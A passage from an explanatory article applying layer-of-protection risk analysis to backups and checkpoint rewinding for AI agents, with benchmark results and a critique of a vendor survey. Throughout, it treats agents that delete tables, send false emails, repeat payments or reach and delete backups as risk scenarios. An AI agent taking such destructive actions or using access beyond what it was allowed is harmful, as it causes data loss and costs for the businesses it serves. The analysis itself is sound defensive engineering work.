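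One agent kept going and tried to recreate the broken files, but its versions didn't match the originals, and it met 9 of the 10 requirements. Another restarted with notes from earlier attempts, which brought back the original files but erased its finished repairs each time. After 26 restarts, it had met 8 requirements. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the point just before it ran the catalog program, so it kept its repairs and got the original files back. It also had a note warning about the setting, and it met all 10 requirements.

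Across the benchmark, AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which the researchers didn't design, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. Restarting with notes succeeded 70.8% of the time there, which was worse than continuing. The researchers also gave the agent another chance at 50 failed runs, starting from the same point. It completed 30% of them with AgentRewind and 8% without it.

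They then removed one part of the system at a time:

| Version | Success rate on MettleBench |
|---|---:|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the conversation | 65.9% |
| No rewinding at all | 62.2% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |

Rewinding without the note was worse than not rewinding, probably because the agent repeated its mistakes. Restoring the conversation without the files was worse still, because the files then didn't match the agent's memory, much like the mismatched restores in Hermes and Cline.

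In these tests, an automatic checker also told the agent that something was wrong and which requirement it had missed, help that an agent often won't have in real use. An agent that has misunderstood its task may see no reason to rewind, and the failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggest that this is common.

AgentRewind restores only the files in the project folder and can't undo calls to outside services. It doesn't repeat the calls made before the chosen checkpoint, because it restores that part of the conversation from a log. But the agent could repeat a call made after the checkpoint unless its note mentions that call. In the transfer to Bob, the agent crashed right after paying, before it could write a note, so it could have learned about the first $500 only from a record kept by other software.

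## How much risk reduction can a restore point be credited with?

In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), analysts credit a safeguard with making a particular harm rarer. They multiply the estimated frequency of the initiating event by the safeguard's probability of failure on demand. If an agent drops the retailer's customer table once a year and the backup fails one time in ten, the retailer permanently loses the table about once in ten years. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) says that each layer of protection typically makes a harm 10 or 100 times rarer. Bridges and Dowell helped create LOPA and were principal authors of its 2001 textbook.

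This calculation leaves out the losses in the nine years in ten when the backup works. In those years the shop still closes for several hours and loses the records customers created after the last backup.

### Two consequences to assess

LOPA assumes that if a layer works, the consequence doesn't happen. *Incorporating Consequence Mitigation into LOPA*, a 2020 conference paper, points out that this is true only of preventive layers. A mitigating layer leaves two consequences to assess, a smaller one if it works and a larger one if it fails. According to the paper, analysts tend to either ignore mitigating layers or give them too much credit by treating them as preventive.

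For the retailer, the two consequences look like this:

| Consequence | Without a backup | With a backup |
|---|---:|---:|
| The retailer permanently loses the customer table | 1 a year | 0.1 a year |
| The shop closes for hours, loses up to a day of records and pays for the recovery work | 0 | 0.9 a year |

Both columns add up to one event a year, because a backup doesn't stop the agent from dropping tables. The retailer can set a limit for each row. It might accept one permanent loss in ten years and one outage a year, in which case the backup is just good enough. A car rental company that can't work without its bookings might find 0.9 outages a year unacceptable.

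AIChE says that a company's risk limits must match the kind of consequence it has analyzed, so the retailer can't use a limit on lost tables to judge whether it sends too many false emails.

### For and against crediting mitigation

The main argument for crediting a backup is that it makes permanent loss rarer, so an analysis that ignores it overstates the risk. Bridges and colleagues report that companies in their industry have tended to overestimate risk and buy safety systems they didn't need. A retailer that ignored its backups might similarly keep agents away from work they could safely do.

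Process-safety analysts can give credit for mitigation. A worksheet for layer of protection analysis (LOPA) from the Safety Users Group has a separate column for additional mitigation, such as dikes (walls that contain a spill). British guidance written after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, lets analysts include mitigation that meets much the same criteria as other protection layers.

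The main argument for crediting only prevention is that analysts easily get mitigation wrong. Suppose the retailer's staff record the consequence as a "four-hour outage" because they know they have a backup, then credit the backup with making that outage ten times rarer. The outage is what happens when the backup works, so they have counted the backup twice and left out the cases where it fails. *LOPA – Going Down the Wrong Path*, another conference paper, says that teams can account for mitigation either in the consequence or as a layer, and that the choice can lead to very different conclusions.

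Partial protection causes a similar problem. An alarm and evacuation plan may protect one worker but only some of a larger group. For the group, the British guidance recommends reducing the estimated consequence instead of counting the plan as a layer. Similarly, a nightly backup can fully protect against losing every customer record, but only partly against losing any orders, because it misses those placed since the last backup. It should count as a layer when analysts assess the first risk, but not the second.

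Mitigation can also cause harm. If a fuel depot's procedures send staff to investigate a suspected leak, more people may be near the vapor when it ignites. Similarly, an agent restored to an earlier state may repeat a payment it has already made.

These are good reasons to list the two consequences on separate lines, but they don't justify giving a backup no credit. A company that insists on a single line should give full credit only to prevention, because a single line can't show the outage separately.

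### Which restore points qualify

The table applies the three criteria from Primatech to four restore points.

| Restore point | Effective? | Independent of the agent? | Auditable? | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot on the same volume | Yes, for files or tables damaged after the snapshot; no, if the volume is lost | Only if the agent can't delete snapshots or the volume | Yes, by opening the snapshot and checking the data | Possible if the agent has only a database password; none if it can delete the volume |
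| Local Git repository | Yes, for committed code; no, for uncommitted edits or the customer table | No, if the agent can run commands in the project folder | Yes, by cloning the repository and building the project | None for an agent with that access |
| Provider's soft delete | Yes, for deletions noticed in time; no, for rows changed or dropped inside a live volume | Only if the agent can't skip the delay, shorten it or empty the trash | Yes, by deleting and restoring a test item; no, for copies that only the provider can see | Possible for the deletions it covers |
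| Immutable copy in another account | Yes, if it predates the damage; no, for leaks, emails or payments | Yes, if the login and encryption key are also out of reach and the lock has no exemption for the agent | Yes, through regular test restores | The strongest candidate of the four |

A local Git repository is still worth having for everyday mistakes, even though it earns no credit here.

According to the British guidance, auditing a layer requires knowing how its performance could get worse, what to check, how often to check it, and how to confirm that the checks took place. A customer can know these things about a scheduled backup but not about hidden copies like those that rescued DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, so hidden copies get no credit for risk reduction.

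CCPS, the industry body behind the LOPA textbook, lists two further attributes that matter for cloud storage. Access security means limiting who can change a safeguard, whether accidentally or deliberately. Management of change means someone formally reviews a change before it takes effect. A backup schedule that an agent can edit while cutting cloud costs has neither attribute.

### The people who detect the damage and decide to restore

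A backup does nothing until someone notices the damage and decides to use it. *Understanding IPL Boundaries* (Dowell, 2018) uses the phrase "Detect, Decide, Deflect" as a reminder that an independent protection layer (IPL) usually has to do all three.

Dowell gives the example of a dike around a fuel tank. If a pipeline keeps filling the tank, the dike will eventually overflow unless someone notices the spill and stops the flow in time. Dowell therefore adds the chance that nobody stops it to the dike's own probability of failure. Analysts often leave this out and record only the dike and its size. A backup with seven days' retention has a similar limit, because a week after the damage, every remaining copy contains it.

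The retailer could estimate its own probability of failure in the same way. Suppose there is a 2% chance that nobody notices the damage before the last clean copy expires, a 1% chance that staff choose the wrong restore point, and a 2% chance that the right one won't load. The total is about 5%, more than twice the chance of a loading failure alone.

Human error can easily account for most of a safeguard's total chance of failure. A pressure relief valve keeps a vessel from bursting only if staff have left open the valves on the pipes leading to and from it. Bridges and colleagues describe data that several companies shared for a later CCPS book. The relief valves themselves failed 0.1% to 2% of the time, but staff had wrongly left a neighboring valve closed about 1% to 4% of the time, even with a tag on it. The book's committee set the failure probability of the whole arrangement at 10%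 until a site proved that its staff did much better or installed a more reliable way to keep the path open. Similarly, a good backup can't be restored if nobody can find its encryption key.

If the person who restores the data also caused the loss, the independence criterion rules out credit for that person's response. Alexey Grigorev approved the command that deleted his course platform and then organized the recovery, so his response would get no credit. That seems harsh when a whole database is missing, because the loss is obvious. It is more reasonable when addresses are scrambled, because the person who approved the change may still believe it was correct. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* does allow credit if a specialist analyzes how likely the person is to notice the error and recover from it.

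By the same reasoning, an analyst shouldn't give the agent that caused the damage any credit for detecting or repairing it. Bridges and colleagues add that the same work group can't be counted twice in one scenario. If the retailer's owner approves every DROP command and also decides when to restore, only one of those safeguards counts.

Detection needs a routine as well. The British guidance gives no credit for occasional, unplanned checks, so waiting for a customer to complain would earn none. It also limits the credit to a tenfold risk reduction for an alarm that runs through a plant's ordinary control system. A similar cap makes sense for an alert in the same cloud account as the agent. Dowell would extend the training to everyone who might have to respond, including whoever covers for the usual administrator during a holiday.

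Two backups can rarely be credited with a hundredfold risk reduction, because both depend on the same people. Suppose there is a 3% chance that nobody notices the damage in time, and each copy separately has a 7% chance of failing. Each copy then fails about 10% of the time, and both fail about 3.5% of the time. Two fully independent copies with the same 10% failure rate would both fail only 1% of the time. Primatech recommends crediting only one of two layers when a common cause could make both fail, which would leave the retailer with a tenfold reduction.

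### A formula for unrecovered harm

Four quantities determine how often an agent causes harm that nobody recovers from:

- *f* is the number of destructive events a year.
- *s* is the share of those events that a restore could cover.
- *r* is the chance that such an event also destroys the restore point.
- *q* is the chance that a surviving restore point fails to restore the data, including failures of detection and decision.

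Every event then has one of four outcomes. The example uses invented values of *f* = 0.5, *s* = 0.8, *r* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.05.

| Outcome | Share of events | Example, events a year |
|---|---|---:|
| The harm is of a kind that no restore reverses | 1 − *s* | 0.100 |
| The event destroys the restore point too | *sr* | 0.040 |
| The restore point survives, but the restore fails | *s*(1 − *r*)*q* | 0.018 |
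| The restore works | *s*(1 − *r*)(1 − *q*) | 0.342 |

Adding the first three shares and multiplying by *f* gives the frequency of unrecovered harm:

*f*[(1 − *s*) + *s*(*r* + (1 − *r*)*q*)] = 0.158 a year

With a restore point, the company would have about one unrecovered event every six years instead of one every two years, plus one successful but disruptive restore every three years.

For data loss alone, excluding events that a restore couldn't cover, the restore point's probability of failure is *r* + (1 − *r*)*q*, or 0.145. It therefore makes permanent data loss about seven times rarer, which falls short of the usual tenfold credit. Better restore drills would barely help, because with *r* at 0.1 even a backup that always loaded would fail 10% of the time. Moving the backup further from the agent's reach would help more. If this lowered *r* to 0.02, the failure probability would drop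 to 0.069 and the restore point would meet the tenfold standard.

The next table compares several improvements, each starting from the same invented values.

| Change | Unrecovered events a year | Restored events a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.158 | 0.342 |
| Halve the restore failures (*q* = 0.025) | 0.149 | 0.351 |
| Move the backup further out of reach (*r* = 0.02) | 0.128 | 0.372 |
| Prevent half of the events that no restore can reverse | 0.108 | 0.342 |
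| Use a perfect backup (*r* = 0, *q* = 0) | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| Prevent half of all destructive events (*f* = 0.25) | 0.079 | 0.171 |

Even a perfect backup leaves 0.1 unrecovered events a year, because it cannot undo payments, leaks or sent messages. Preventing half of all events leaves fewer unrecovered events and also halves the number of outages. Holding outgoing emails and payments for review could achieve the result in the fourth row, which is close to that of a perfect backup and requires no change to the backups.

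The formula puts each event in a single class, but an agent can drop a table and send 300 false emails in the same session. LOPA pairs one cause with one consequence, so the analyst should treat the lost table and the emails as two scenarios and credit the backup only for the table.

The formula also assumes that staff test restores often enough relative to how often they need them. Bridges and colleagues give an example of a layer that staff test once a year and need ten times a year, with a failure probability of 0.01. Multiplying the ten uses by this probability gives 0.1 accidents a year, but the correct figure is about 0.02, because that is how often the layer breaks. A developer who rewinds a coding agent every day is in a similar position, since they would discover a broken checkpoint system the next day. This correction applies only to silent faults, which are part of *q*. It does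 not apply to *r*, the chance that the agent destroys the restore point, because that risk is present in every event.

### Whether easy undo makes people less careful

People sometimes take more risks when a safeguard makes mistakes seem less serious, a pattern known as risk compensation. A company that trusts its backups might stop reviewing an agent's commands or give it broader permissions, which would raise *f*.

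Cline's advice to rely on checkpoints instead of step-by-step approval suggests the same. But it doesn't show what users do, so the increases in *f* below are assumptions.

If *f* doubled from 0.5 to 1, the example company would have 0.316 unrecovered events a year. That is twice as many as before but still fewer than the 0.5 it would have with no backup and more careful staff. The backup would leave the company worse off by this measure only if *f* more than tripled. But doubling *f* would raise the harms that no restore reverses from 0.1 to 0.2 a year, so customers would receive more false emails than if the company had never had a backup.

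Broader permissions could raise *r* as well, because an agent with more access can reach more backups. If *f* doubled and *r* rose from 0.1 to 0.3, the company would have 0.468 unrecovered events a year, and the backup would lose almost all its benefit.

People might instead become less careful only where a restore would help. If staff stopped reviewing file edits but still approved every payment, only restorable events would increase. If these doubled, there would be 0.216 unrecovered events a year, with no increase in irreversible ones. That may be acceptable in exchange for faster work.

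A toolmaker could measure the effect of checkpoints by turning them on for a random half of its new users, then comparing how often the two groups approve commands without review and how often their agents delete something by mistake.

### The survey in which 79% had reversed an agent's action

*Safe to Resume?* cites a survey in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action, a figure that seems to offer a value for *f*. The survey comes from Kore.ai, which sells software for building and controlling agents. The polling firm Propeller Insights questioned 408 IT and engineering leaders at US companies in May 2026, all of them already running agents in production.

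Kore.ai describes the 79% in two different ways. In the press release, *New Kore.ai Survey* (2026), it is the share who "have had to reverse an action taken by an AI agent". On the report page, *Agent Productivity Index 2026* (2026), it is the share of consequential autonomous actions that required manual reversal. A later article, *Are your AI agents production-ready?* (2026), gives the second version as 79.4%.

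A company that reversed one of its agents' 10,000 actions would count fully under the first version, but its reversal rate under the second would be 0.01%. The first version is more plausible because, according to the survey's methodology, percentages are the share of respondents who chose each answer. The survey may also have put the question only to the 82% whose agents had taken consequential actions, in which case about 65% of all respondents had reversed one.

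Even on that reading, we can't derive *f* from the figure. It doesn't show how many actions each company reversed or over what period, or whether anyone used a restore point. Some respondents had agents that approve or deny requests, and a manager who grants a refund the agent refused has reversed an action without restoring any data. Kore.ai also benefits commercially from alarming results.

The survey's other answers are more useful, although they too are self-reported. Half the respondents said they detect malfunctions within one to four hours, and another third said four to eight. Most could therefore act within a 48-hour soft-delete period, but these answers cover only malfunctions that someone noticed. Full recovery took more than four hours for 30% of respondents, and 93% of those who had reversed an action called it costly and disruptive. These figures support listing the smaller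 consequence separately.

ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports a similar figure from a different survey, in which 74% of companies had shut down or rolled back a customer-service agent. "Rolled back" here means that the company withdrew the agent, not that it reversed one of the agent's actions.

### Data that could replace the invented values

To estimate *f*, a company needs a log of every destructive event, including those that staff reversed within minutes. It also needs to record how much its agents work, because ten deletions in a hundred tasks call for a different response than ten in a million. News reports include neither number. They also overrepresent dramatic cases in which the backups disappeared, so an estimate of *r* based on them would probably be too high.

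Companies tend to record too few near misses. Bridges and colleagues say there should be 20 to 100 near-miss reports for each actual loss, but the chemical industry has about two. They count the discovery of any failed layer of protection as a near miss. By that standard, an administrator who finds an empty backup folder should report it even if no agent has deleted anything.

The same log can provide *s*, if staff note whether each restore reversed all the harm. Restore drills provide part of *q*. To measure the rest, someone could plant a harmless error in a test database and time how long staff take to notice it.

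*r* is the hardest value to estimate from experience. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 2% would take about 150 restorable events in which no restore point was lost. At 0.4 such events a year, the example company would need more than 300 years. Hosting providers could collect that many much sooner, because they handle deletions and restores for thousands of customers. A single company can learn more by trying to delete a test backup with the agent's permissions.

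Bridges and colleagues warn that even established LOPA values are typically uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. They compare LOPA with the calculations behind nuclear plant licenses, which predicted one core meltdown per million reactor-years. They count eight meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, almost 900 times the predicted rate. Outsiders can't check three of the eight because they are unpublished, but the other five alone would give a rate more than 500 times the prediction. Errors in the separate values also may not cancel out, because a company that neglects its restore tests probably neglects its permissions too, which would make both *q* and *r* worse than it thinks.

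They therefore trust comparisons between safeguards more than the absolute numbers. In the example, preventing half of all events would reduce risk more than a perfect backup whether *f* was 0.05 or 5. But that ranking depends on *s*. If a restore could cover more than about 87% of events, with *r* and *q* unchanged, the perfect backup would reduce risk more. A company deciding between better backups and tighter permissions should therefore start by sorting its past incidents by whether a restore could have reversed them.
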